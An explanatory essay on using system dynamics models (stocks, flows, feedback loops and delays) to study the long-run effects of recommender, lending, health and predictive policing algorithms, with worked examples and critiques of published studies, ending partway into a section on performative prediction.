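# System dynamics models as predictors of the long-run effects of recommender and allocation systems, and the limits of validating them

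## Stocks, flows and feedback loops

System dynamics is a method of modelling change over time with stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops, usually in a computer simulation. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it in the 1950s to explain why a manufacturer's workforce kept swinging between extra shifts and mass layoffs. Analysts have since applied it to cities, drug addiction, public health and the world economy. It suits problems in which the effects of a decision take years to appear and then alter the conditions for the next decision. Software that decides what people see, or who gets a loan, may well have such effects.

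A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user sees by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. An allocation system scores or ranks people or places to decide which of them get a scarce good, a service or scrutiny, such as a loan, a place in a care programme or a police patrol. Both commonly use a statistical model that developers fit to records of past behaviour and then refit, or retrain, as new records come in. The system itself partly shapes those new records. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback loop in recommenders, where people's choices supply the training data and the recommendations then influence their next choices. Similarly, a lender finds out who repays only among the people it lent to, and its decision may also change an applicant's finances before they next apply.

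Companies often test a change to such a system with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups for a few weeks. This is often enough. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the experience of technology companies, cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. It also lists cases where the effect is more likely to change sign, such as changes to content quality and games that make more money from players but later lose them. But two months is short for a harm that builds over years. A comparison between groups also misses effects that both groups share. If one retrained model serves everybody, its drift cancels out of the difference. In the simulations that Barlacchi and colleagues built from Amazon purchases and Last.fm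 listening histories, runs in which users followed more recommendations could end with more varied individual consumption than runs in which they followed fewer. Yet when the rate of following stayed fixed, variety fell over time, so comparing only the endpoints would have given the wrong direction of change.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates or drains over time, such as active users or people in debt. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or empties. One equation connects them:

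dS/dt = inflow − outflow

Here S is the stock and dS/dt is its rate of change. Hand calculation is easier in monthly steps, where next month's stock is this month's stock, plus what came in during the month, minus what went out.

People often misjudge how a stock changes in response to its flows. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) reports giving MIT graduate students a graph of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asking them to draw the level in the tub. Only 36% succeeded, and many drew a level that copied the shape of the flow. Another task showed the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. Of 172 participants, 94% could tell when the most people entered, but only 42% could tell when the store was fullest, which is the moment when departures overtake arrivals. Confusing a stock with its flow can also hide slow harm. If the number of people falling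 into debt each month declines, a monthly chart looks like good news, but the total number in debt keeps rising as long as more people fall into debt than get out of it.

### Loops, and a worked example

A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. Suppose a service has 1,000 active users. Each month, every 100 users bring in 10 friends, and 6 of every 100 leave.

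| Month | Users at start | Join | Leave | Users at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 1,040 |
| 2 | 1,040 | 104 | 62 | 1,082 |
| 3 | 1,082 | 108 | 65 | 1,125 |
| 4 | 1,125 | 112 | 67 | 1,170 |

When the service has more users, more people join, which adds still more users in a reinforcing loop. More people also leave, which reduces the number of users in a balancing loop. The reinforcing loop is stronger, so the service grows by 4% a month, doubles in about 18 months and, on these assumptions, keeps growing indefinitely.

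Sterman advises modellers to ask whether the pool behind any such inflow is really unlimited. Suppose the pool is 10,000 people, and anyone who leaves goes back into it. Word of mouth then weakens as the service spreads, because more of the friends users approach have already joined. The number of people who join each month is 10% of users multiplied by the share of the pool that has not yet joined. In the first month 90 people join instead of 100, and the total reaches 1,030. The monthly gain increases until the service passes 2,000 users, in its third year, and then shrinks. Growth ends at 4,000 users, when 240 people join and 240 leave each month. This limit results from the two loops acting together and was not assumed in advance.

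Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round a loop multiplies a small disturbance. If 6% of users leave each month, the average user stays about 17 months. If every 100 users also recruit 10 friends a month from an unlimited pool, the average user recruits about 1.7 others before leaving, so the gain is about 1.7. An advertising campaign that brings in 100 extra users then leads to 167 more, who bring in another 278. If every 100 users recruit only 5 friends a month, the gain drops to 0.83, so the 100 extra users bring in 83, who bring in 69, and the campaign's effect fades. In a simple repeated loop like this one, a disturbance dies out if the absolute value of the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

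Identifying a feedback loop is far from enough to predict its effects. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes several reinforcing loops among users, the recommender and content creators, and argues that they amplify biases. How much they amplify them, and whether the amplification levels off, depends on the loops' gains and on any balancing loops that counteract them.

### What a delay does

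Balancing loops are mostly safe when they have no delays. For example, suppose an office wants 1,000 households in a rent-support programme and has 600. Each month it adds or removes enough households to close half the gap between the target and the number in its records. The table compares an office with up-to-date records to one whose records are two months behind, assuming that enrolment had been 600 for some time.

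| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current records | 600 | 800 | 900 | 950 | 975 | 988 | 994 | 997 | 998 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Two months late | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,050 | 900 | 800 | 775 |

When records arrive late, the programme reaches its target in month 2, but the files still show 600 households, so the office adds another 200. Enrolment rises to 1,300 before the office starts cutting, and the cuts continue after enrolment has fallen back to the target. These swings gradually shrink. If the office tried to close the whole gap each month, they would grow instead, and by month 7 its rule would produce a negative number of households.

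People do much the same in a classroom board game that Sterman (2002) describes in *System Dynamics*. Players run a beer supply chain with a single product, each with one customer and one supplier. Their average costs are ten times higher than the lowest achievable, largely because they keep correcting a shortage after they have already ordered enough to end it.

### Diagrams and simulations

A causal loop diagram shows variables as words and influences as arrows. Other things being equal, a plus sign on an arrow means that raising the cause raises the effect, and a minus sign means that raising the cause lowers it. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing. The diagram is quick to draw and easy to discuss, but it shows only the direction of each influence, not its strength. A diagram of the word-of-mouth service looks the same whether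 100 users bring in 10 friends a month or 5, but with an unlimited pool of potential users, the service grows by 4% a month in the first case and shrinks by 1% a month in the second.

A stock-and-flow model adds to the diagram a starting value for each stock, an equation for each flow, and a number for each rate and delay. A computer can then step the model forward month by month, as in the tables above. Most real models contain too many nonlinear relationships to solve with algebra, so simulation is the only way to find out how they behave.

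In 1995 an executive at General Motors worried that used-car superstores were hurting new-car sales. As Sterman tells it, the analyst Nick Pudar and a consultant, Mark Paich, spent a day sketching the stocks of new and used cars and the loops between them, and Pudar turned the sketch into a working simulation overnight. The industry liked leasing because it brought customers back sooner, and leases grew from 4.1% of new-car sales in 1990 to more than 22% in 1997. The model included the cars as well as the customers. Two to four years after signing, each leased car came back as a nearly new used car, cheap enough to tempt people who would otherwise have bought a new one. Executives knew that some of these cars would return, but most gave the problem little weight. A lease added to that month's sales figures, while the harm to new-car sales came only when the lease ended. Sterman, a leading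 advocate of system dynamics, presents the case as a success for the method.

### From appliance factories to public policy

System dynamics began with a similar puzzle. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls that people from General Electric could not explain why their household appliance plants needed extra shifts in some years and dismissed half the workforce a few years later. He asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then worked out the consequences week by week in a notebook, with columns for inventories, employees and orders. The company's own rules, acting through delays, were enough to make employment swing even if incoming orders never changed, so the instability did not require a business cycle, the obvious explanation. Software followed in 1958 and a book, *Industrial Dynamics*, in 1961, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay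 W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*.

System dynamics moved into public policy partly because John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, took the office next to Forrester's in 1968. Their conversations led to *Urban Dynamics*. Its model implied that building low-cost housing made poor districts poorer, because the housing took up land that employers could have used and drew in people who needed jobs. City officials hated it, at least at first. Forrester next modelled world population, industry, resources, food and pollution for the Club of Rome, a private group, and a team under his former student Dennis Meadows extended that model in *The Limits to Growth*. *Computer Modeling*, by Donella Meadows, another member of the world-model team, describes an early simulation of heroin addiction in New York, made for a neighbourhood mental health clinic. In that model, cutting off the supply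 of heroin raised street crime in the short term, because the price went up and addicts had to steal more to pay it.

Forrester (1971) argues in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* that a policy which improves a system in the short run usually degrades it in the long run. If this were true of software, launch tests would usually favor changes that do harm later. The Netflix comparison is evidence against "usually", at least for product changes judged over two months. Forrester based the claim on models of companies, cities and the world, which can show how such a reversal might happen but not how often it does. Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Dennis Meadows generally overstated the case for their world model.

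### Three kinds of prediction

Part of that quarrel was about what the models were for. A model can be used to predict a number at a given date, such as how many users a service will have in three years. It can also be used to predict a pattern of behaviour, such as growth, levelling off or oscillation, or to rank policies, for instance by estimating whether money is better spent on keeping users or on recruiting them.

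The founders of system dynamics used their models to study patterns of behaviour and design policies, and did not present the numerical outputs as predictions. Lane (2012), in *What Is A 'Policy Insight'?*, traces this position back to Forrester's earliest writings, and argues that neither *World Dynamics*, Forrester's book on the first world model, nor *The Limits to Growth* made forecasts. Some readers understandably thought they did, since in one of the runs that Forrester printed in 1971, world population peaks in 2030 and falls to a sixth of that peak within 20 years. Lane also concedes that clients often feel a qualitative answer gives them too little, and that some practitioners, notably those who model large projects and legal disputes, make a coherent case for forecasting with these models.

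The word-of-mouth service gives the modest position some support. Suppose the modeller assumed a pool of 10,000 people but the true pool is 8,000. The service then settles at 3,200 users, so the forecast of 4,000 is a quarter too high. The model is still right that growth levels off, and it still ranks two possible changes correctly. With the assumed pool, cutting monthly departures from 6% to 5% lifts the final level to 5,000, while raising word of mouth from 10% to 11% lifts it only to about 4,550. With the true pool, the figures are 4,000 and about 3,640, so cutting departures still has the larger effect.

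A mistake in the model structure (which variables it contains, which affect which, and the form of each equation) can do more damage. The example let people who leave return to the pool, where a friend might persuade them again. If leavers never return to the pool, it runs down, and the service peaks at roughly 1,600 users and then loses nearly all of them. Cutting departures still gives the higher peak, but the service levelled off in the example only because the model returned leavers to the pool.

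## Turning a deployed learning system into a stock-and-flow model

In the word-of-mouth example, one decision about where leavers go determined whether the service levelled off or collapsed. Modelling a working recommender or lender takes many such decisions. The usual order is to draw the problem as a curve over time, set the model's boundary, choose the stocks, write an equation for each flow, put in numbers and simulate. Modellers often go through these steps several times, returning to an earlier one when a result looks strange.

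### The problem and the boundary

System dynamicists start from a curve called a reference mode, which shows how a variable has behaved so far and usually how people hope or fear it will behave. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) warn in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* against picking a variable just because data on it already exist.

The choice of outcome determines what the model has to include. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small group that began in 2019 to model racial bias in algorithms that help diagnose disease. The organisers first graphed the algorithm's accuracy over time, but participants replaced it with the share of people developing a condition who get effective treatment. A model of accuracy needs little more than a loop between screening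 and training data, whereas a model of treatment also needs trust in doctors, insurance, waiting times and people who die undiagnosed. In such a model, a better algorithm may do little for patients.

The boundary separates what the model calculates from what the modeller fixes in advance or leaves out. The health model calculates screening, treatment, deaths, trust and the algorithm's performance from one another. Insurance coverage and the availability of treatment are fixed inputs. The model leaves out false positives, where the algorithm finds a disease that is not there, so nobody in it suffers from needless treatment and flagging more people can only help.

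### Five places where a decision feeds back

Some stocks in a learning system are easy to overlook, such as the records a developer has stored for training. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) followed a decision through the steps that produce it and identified five places where it can feed back. Their list covers every case they found in 24 papers. The examples below are theirs, but the paper uses block diagrams, so the last column gives a translation into stocks.

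| What the decision changes | Example | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of people | A voice assistant misunderstands non-native speakers, who stop using it | Active users in each group |
| The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion | Readers' opinions |
| The measured features | Repaying a loan raises a credit score, and defaulting lowers it | Credit scores on file |
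| The outcome | A lender charges a risky applicant more interest, which makes default more likely | Recorded defaults |
| The training data | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them | Records available for training |

A person's actual traits and the features the system measures need separate stocks, because a decision can change one without changing the other. When a college publishes its admission rule, applicants may study harder or may just practise the entrance test. A model with a single "qualification" stock would show better students in both cases.

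Feedback through outcomes is also easy to confuse with feedback through training data, since both affect stored records. Charging a borrower more interest affects whether the loan fails, so the lender's records partly reflect its own prices. If the lender refuses the loan instead, it has no record of whether the borrower would have repaid. The effect on outcomes creates a feedback loop only if the lender later uses those outcomes, for example to retrain its model.

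The stock that describes a person, such as their skills, is often the hardest to observe. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers. It gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. If those programmes work, people who miss out become less employable, and their low scores then appear accurate. A modeller would want to include job seekers' skills as a stock, but might have to infer them from who found work.

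### A lending model, from diagram to equations

Martin and colleagues built a small model of lending to illustrate the method. Their causal loop diagram links borrowers, payments made, loan defaults, average credit score and loans received. In the reinforcing loop, more borrowers make more payments, which raise the average score, and a higher score leads to more loans and so more borrowers. In the balancing loop, more borrowers also lead to more defaults, which lower the score and result in fewer loans.

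In the stock-and-flow version, borrowers and average credit score become the stocks. Loans received becomes the flow into the stock of borrowers, and defaults become a flow out. The modellers also had to add an outflow that was not in the diagram, for people who pay off their loans. "Payments made" turns into a rate at which the average score rises, which slows as the score approaches its maximum of 850. The equation for borrowers is:

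dO/dt = r − p − f

Here O is the number of borrowers, r is new loans per year, p is loans paid off per year and f is defaults per year. In the main text, p equals the number of borrowers times the probability of repayment, divided by the average loan term. The appendix gives the same equation without dividing by the loan term. Both versions fit the diagram, but they behave very differently. Suppose 1,000 people have loans, 60% of them will eventually repay, nobody new borrows, and defaults occur at the same pace as repayments.

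| Loan term in the equation | Repaid per year, at first | Defaults per year, at first | Defaults within 10 years | Defaults in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 years | 60 | 40 | 253 | 400 |
| 46 years | 13 | 9 | 78 | 400 |

The 46-year loan follows from one of the policies that Martin and colleagues tested. The lender in their model wants to raise profits while lending to more people. It can halve the credit score it requires, from 400 to 200, or give longer loans to people with low scores. The model has two groups that both start with an average score of 550, but one group has an 80% chance of repaying and the other has a 60% chance. Each simulation runs for 20 years, and the policy changes in year 10.

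The two policies raised profits by almost the same amount. Longer loans raised average scores in both groups, with the larger increase in the group less likely to repay. Lowering the threshold widened the gap between the groups. Martin and colleagues conclude that policies that look equivalent to the lender can affect borrowers very differently, and that a model with feedback is needed to see this.

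These runs are weak evidence for the general point, though it is plausible. The formula in the appendix gives people with a score of 550 a loan term of about 46 years, but the simulation stops ten years after the change. As the table shows, most of the defaults would then come after the simulation ends. Some of the gain may be real, because longer loans give borrowers more time to raise their scores through regular payments, but much of it may only reflect delayed defaults. The paper notes that scores followed nearly the same paths with no policy change as with the lower threshold, so the gap would have widened anyway, because one group repays less often.

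The arrow from credit score to loans received, which has only a plus sign in the diagram, also needed an equation. With an average score of 550, the formula in the appendix approves more than 99.9% of applicants at either threshold, so it could not have produced the reported rise in profits. If one constant had the opposite sign, the formula would approve 76% at the old threshold and 99.7% at the new one, so the printed sign is probably a misprint. The diagram's plus sign is correct for either version of the formula.

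The modeler must also decide where the model ends. Stock-and-flow diagrams draw these boundaries as clouds, which supply or absorb people without limit. In the appendix, half of a population of 10,000 applies for a loan every year, however many already have one. With ten-year loans and most applications approved, the number of borrowers would exceed the population in about three years. The solution is to take current borrowers out of the pool of applicants, as with the word-of-mouth service. People who default also flow into a cloud. Their defaults lower the average score, but nothing stops them from returning the next year as ordinary applicants.

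Martin and colleagues used illustrative numbers and did not fit them to lending data. Where data are missing, they suggest using values that fit the views of people who know the system, then varying them to see when the behaviour changes. This is better than leaving a variable out, which amounts to assuming that it has no effect. But changing the values cannot add a feedback loop that the model lacks. Pagan and colleagues point out that lending can involve all five kinds of feedback. In this model the credit score responds to past decisions, and longer loans change when defaults happen, but the application rate and each group's chance of repaying never change. The model also has no stock of training data, so it cannot show what happens when the lender retrains.

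### Who supplies the structure

Developers may know little about how people react to a refused loan or a missed diagnosis. In community-based system dynamics, people affected by a problem learn the method and help build the model. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue for this approach in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. Their main example is a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a measure of need. It underestimated the needs of sick Black patients, who had spent less because they had less access to care. Martin and colleagues think that involving Black patients early on would probably have prevented the mistake. They may be right, but the paper includes no trial of the idea and no simulation.

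The health project that Kuhlberg and colleagues describe went much further. It grew out of a workshop at the Data for Black Lives conference. Three organisers held four 90-minute video calls, each with two to six participants, and eight people took part in all. Between calls, the organisers turned the discussion into equations. Some of the model's most important features came from the participants. For example, trust in medicine depends on two stocks of memories, one of successful treatments and one of deaths that people blame on poor care. In the model, deaths take twice as long to forget, an estimate based on the participants' experience.

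The organisers then simulated 20 years for Black and White Americans. Raising the screening rate by 15% increased the share of Black Americans who got treatment by only about 2%, partly because the algorithm kept missing cases and the resulting deaths held back trust. The organisers also compared two rules for collecting extra training data. Deciding separately for each group when to stop did less good than collecting data from everybody until the algorithm seemed good enough on average, even though it sounds fairer. Black patients in the model trust doctors less, so fewer of them come back after a missed diagnosis and fewer of the algorithm's errors are discovered. The algorithm therefore looks better for Black patients when it is actually worse for them, and developers stop collecting their data too soon.

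This warning is useful even if the numbers are wrong, since it requires only that errors come to light when patients return and that one group returns less often. The size of the effect is less certain because, although some of the inputs came from published data, the modellers started the simulation in equilibrium and had no historical trend to compare it with. They also point out that the data available for such a test come from the same biased system. And they doubt that developers monitor and retrain algorithms in this way. It may be more common to build an algorithm to a fixed standard and use it until something better comes along, in which case the loop describes a possible process rather than current practice.

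Participants can also disagree about the loops. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, draws rival political views of fairness as causal graphs. In one view the data are sound, so a fair algorithm ignores race, while in another, past discrimination has distorted the data, so a fair algorithm corrects for it. Lam also combines three standard patterns from the systems literature into one loop diagram: success attracts more resources, growth runs into limits, and reliance on a quick fix displaces a lasting solution. Lam concludes from this diagram that ignoring group membership disadvantages the weaker group at first but not in the long run, while affirmative action works at first but does harm later.

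A loop diagram cannot establish this. In Lam's diagram, extra resources make the disadvantaged group more successful through one path, while dependence on outside help makes it less successful through another, and the diagram does not show which effect is stronger. A later conference version of Lam's *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* applies the argument to gaps in income and wealth between racial groups in the United States. Lam presents the medians for each group alongside a history of policy, and concedes that the success of Asian Americans may partly reflect who chose to immigrate, but does not provide a simulation to compare with those figures.

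Language models may make it easier to take part in building these models. At Google, Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025) built *SYMBIOSIS*, a searchable collection of system dynamics models with an assistant that explains diagrams in plain language and drafts new ones from a user's description. They tested the assistant only cursorily and reported no simulations or comparisons with data. Martin also worked on the lending and health models, so much of this work comes from one small group of researchers.

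Other researchers have tested more carefully how well language models draft causal diagrams. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) compared 11 models, and OpenAI's o1 scored 100% at turning written descriptions into causal links. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran 53 tests on later models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 47, including all 24 that required a diagram of a described system. No model passed more than two of the three tests of harder causal reasoning, though three tests are too few to show much. Newer models would probably do better. But a perfect score only means that the diagram matches the text, so if the text is wrong about what causes what, the diagram will be wrong too.

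A causal diagram alone is not enough to run a simulation. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) uses a language model to turn a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and others into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of weighted causal arrows that a computer can run. The method is meant to predict how a system behaves from causal rules in a text, even if the text never discusses that behavior. Articles may suggest that one thing strongly affects another, but they rarely give a rate per month or the length of a delay, which a stock-and-flow model needs. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025), which extracts large causal maps, leaves equations to future work and states that human experts will still have to specify, calibrate and validate them.

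### What an average hides

The model treats everyone in a stock as identical. In the lending model, an average score of 550 could mean that everyone has 550, or that half the group has 350 and half has 750. A lender with a strict threshold of 400 approves everyone in the first case and only half in the second. The model's smooth approval formula partly addresses this, but it implicitly assumes a particular spread of scores, which may change as people repay or default.

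Pagan and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating 1,000 users individually. The users belong to two groups, and a recommender decides whether to show each user a certain item. In one version, users who do not see the item leave, and each is replaced by a new user who is more likely to come from the larger group. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89, but a chart of total users would not have shown this because the total stayed at 1,000. In another version, nobody leaves, but users become more interested in the item if they see it and less interested if they don't. Interest then moved towards the extremes. If half the users start at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other half at 0.3, and they end near 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 at both the start and the end.

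The users are invented and there is only one item, so the figures do not forecast anything about a real platform. They also do not prove that a stock-and-flow model would have failed, since one with a separate stock for each group could show both patterns, at least roughly. The health model did something similar for Black and White Americans. But the number of stocks multiplies with each attribute added. Two groups, ten bands of credit score, five levels of debt and three kinds of employment already make 300 stocks, with flows between many of them.

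At that point it is usually simpler to build an agent-based model, which gives each simulated person their own characteristics and rules. It is also better when it matters who is connected to whom, or when a group is so small that chance could wipe it out. However, the modeller has to specify how individuals behave, often with little evidence, and run the simulation many times to distinguish patterns from chance. It can also be hard to work out which feedback loop caused a result.

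A few aggregate stocks become inadequate sooner for recommender systems than for most allocation systems, because a recommender uses each person's own history and some of its possible harms exist only at the level of the individual. If a thousand listeners each hear only one artist, and each hears a different one, total listening is very varied even though no individual's listening is. For a lending system, a modeller can often use a few stocks to answer a question such as how many households will be in debt in ten years, as long as the stocks are split wherever the lender's rule treats people differently.

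## When a system retrains on its own outputs

In a retraining loop, which the lending model in the previous section lacked, a system's decisions shape the data that developers use to train its next version. Suppose that a lender's model overstates the risk of default in one district by 10 units, and that each retraining multiplies the error by the loop gain, g. After n rounds the error is:

10 × gⁿ

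If an error starts at 10 units and each round of retraining multiplies it by g, then after ten rounds it is about 1.1 units when g is 0.8 and about 16 when g is 1.05. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, since after one round the errors are 8 and 10.5.

The error can be large even when the gain is below 1, because new errors may keep coming in. If each round of records adds 1 unit of error, the total settles at 1/(1 − g), which is 5 units when g is 0.8 and 20 when g is 0.95. The gain depends on what gets into the records, how much weight it has there and how people react to the decisions. Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, shows how much these details matter.

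### An urn model of patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing software as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each day, the model draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, but crimes in the other area add no balls.

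If a visit to either area has the same chance of finding a crime, the officer never learns that the areas are alike. The share of red balls, which represents one area's share of patrols, settles at a random level whose probability distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. An early lead persists because the extra patrols find enough extra crime to sustain it.

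Now suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, black ones at first arrive 1.1 times as fast as red ones. Once the urn reaches that ratio, the officer visits B 1.1 times as often as A, so black balls arrive 1.21 times as fast. The ratio of black to red among new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio in the urn, so the urn's ratio keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, although it has only 52% of the crime.

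"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and we ignore chance, B's share takes nearly 40 years of daily patrols to reach 55%. For it to reach 90%, the number of red balls would have to grow more than three-billion-fold. The change is so slow because no ball leaves this urn, so each new one changes the mix less than the last.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, which is closer to software that trains only on recent crimes. Once most of the original balls are gone, the move from 50% to 90% takes between six and seven years, again ignoring chance. With so few balls left, chance alone could send all the patrols to one area sooner, possibly the area with less crime. The runaway can therefore happen within a decade if old records are dropped at this rate, but would take longer than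 any city lasts if the police keep them all.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to drug use. Over 1,000 simulated days, the forgetting urn converged on sending every patrol to that area.

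Most predictive policing software also uses crimes that residents report, which enter the records no matter where officers are. Ensign and colleagues say that these reports weaken the runaway feedback but don't remove the error. Their formula suggests that the remaining error is small. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the busier Oakland area gets about 60% of patrols, three percentage points too many. But the formula assumes that residents of both areas report crimes at the true rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts with lower reporting rates got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

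The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw away some of the crimes that officers discover. The more often police visit an area, the more of its discoveries the software ignores. Suppose that A gets 90% of 1,000 visits and that 10% of visits to either area find a crime. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software keeps 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B, which leaves nine from each, as it should. In general, if A's share of visits is x and visits find crimes at rates λ_A and λ_B, the software adds records in these proportions:

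A : B = x(1 − x)λ_A : (1 − x)xλ_B = λ_A : λ_B

The share of visits cancels out, so the records reflect the crime rates alone. Ensign and colleagues tried the filter on a version of PredPol, a commercial program, that trained on the previous 180 days. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The filter kept the split between areas around the right level, though still noisy, whereas without it the split varied widely from run to run. The filter requires an accurate record of where officers went, and it cannot help if officers notice a larger share of the crime in one area than in the other.

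### Looking for the runaway in real cities

In the urn model, patrols discover crime but never prevent it. If patrols do prevent crime, there is also a population loop, in which the system's decisions change the people it serves and therefore the data they produce. This is a balancing loop, because more patrols reduce crime, which leads to fewer records and then fewer patrols.

There is good evidence that this loop exists. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a 12-month experiment in Pittsburgh. Police sent extra patrols to predicted hot spots in one half of each police zone, switching halves every week. Hot spots with extra patrols had 25.3% fewer serious violent crimes than those without, a difference of 24 crimes, and the researchers found no sign that crime had moved elsewhere. They chose the long-standing hot spots by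 averaging the past 12 months of crime. Since no place got extra patrols two weeks in a row, a one-quarter fall in crime during patrolled weeks would have lowered that average by about an eighth at most. That could drop a borderline place from the list, but probably not one with far more crime than its neighbours.

Not all trials have found such a large effect. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* cites a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime. In Philadelphia, marked cars in predicted areas cut property crime by 31%, but the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe explained at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that this was about three crimes in three months.

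Whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing may depend on the type of crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its forecasts. This changed which map areas, or boxes, officers saw. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had seen with similar ones that they had not. For every 1,000 boxes shown to officers, there were about three fewer serious property and violent crimes, a fall of roughly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because officers were nearby to hear the shots or residents expected a quick response. PredPol used both kinds of record, and if it counted them equally, the balancing effect (fewer crimes) was about six times as strong as the reinforcing one (more gunshot calls).

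Jabri's data also show that patrols moved around. Of the 1,924 boxes that PredPol selected at least once in about nine months, 83% were on the map for 30 or fewer day shifts, and about 6% were on it for more than 100. The boxes in that 6% could be places where a runaway feedback loop had taken hold or just places with a lot of crime, and the counts can't be used to tell which.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial that tested for bias in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas, without knowing whether an algorithm or a human analyst had been randomly assigned to choose them. The ethnic mix of people arrested was about the same on the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but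 those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. Two of the researchers had helped to found PredPol. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, there are few independent reviews of predictive policing because the companies that sell it have not released their raw data.

The trial is fair evidence that switching to the algorithm for a day did not change who got arrested, but much weaker evidence about a runaway. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car thefts, not from arrests, so extra arrests could not attract more patrols. The days were also not independent. If patrols on Monday distorted the records, the algorithm and the analyst would both have had those records on Tuesday, and the distortion could have cancelled out of the comparison. The longest of the three experiments lasted 239 days, and in the forgetting urn B's share rises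 from 50% to only about 56% in that time.

A better test would give several districts their own copies of the software, each training only on its own district's data, and follow the patrols for years. Sending some patrols to random places would also help. No field study described above did this. Even basic records are scarce. Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* reports that only one of 38 police agencies supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in PredPol's boxes, and those data were sparse. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that many of the early programmes have ended or changed, so the opportunity to study them may have passed.

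Semsar and colleagues later simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with high crime counts. Both developed bias through feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the less fair of the two in a longer run. A retraining loop can amplify bias in either direction, depending on the records. When the software trained on all the crime records from 2018 and 2019, it sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland.

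### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a lender's higher interest rate makes default more likely. They ask when repeated retraining on the results settles down. At each round the developers choose the parameters that would have worked best on the data the last model produced:

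θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θₜ)

The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. Retraining is certain to converge if ε < γ/β, where:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's parameters, the numbers that training chooses |
| D(θ) | The distribution of data that results from using model θ |
| ε | Sensitivity: when the parameters move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε |
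| β | Smoothness: the most that the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data move by one unit |
| γ | Strong convexity: the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum |

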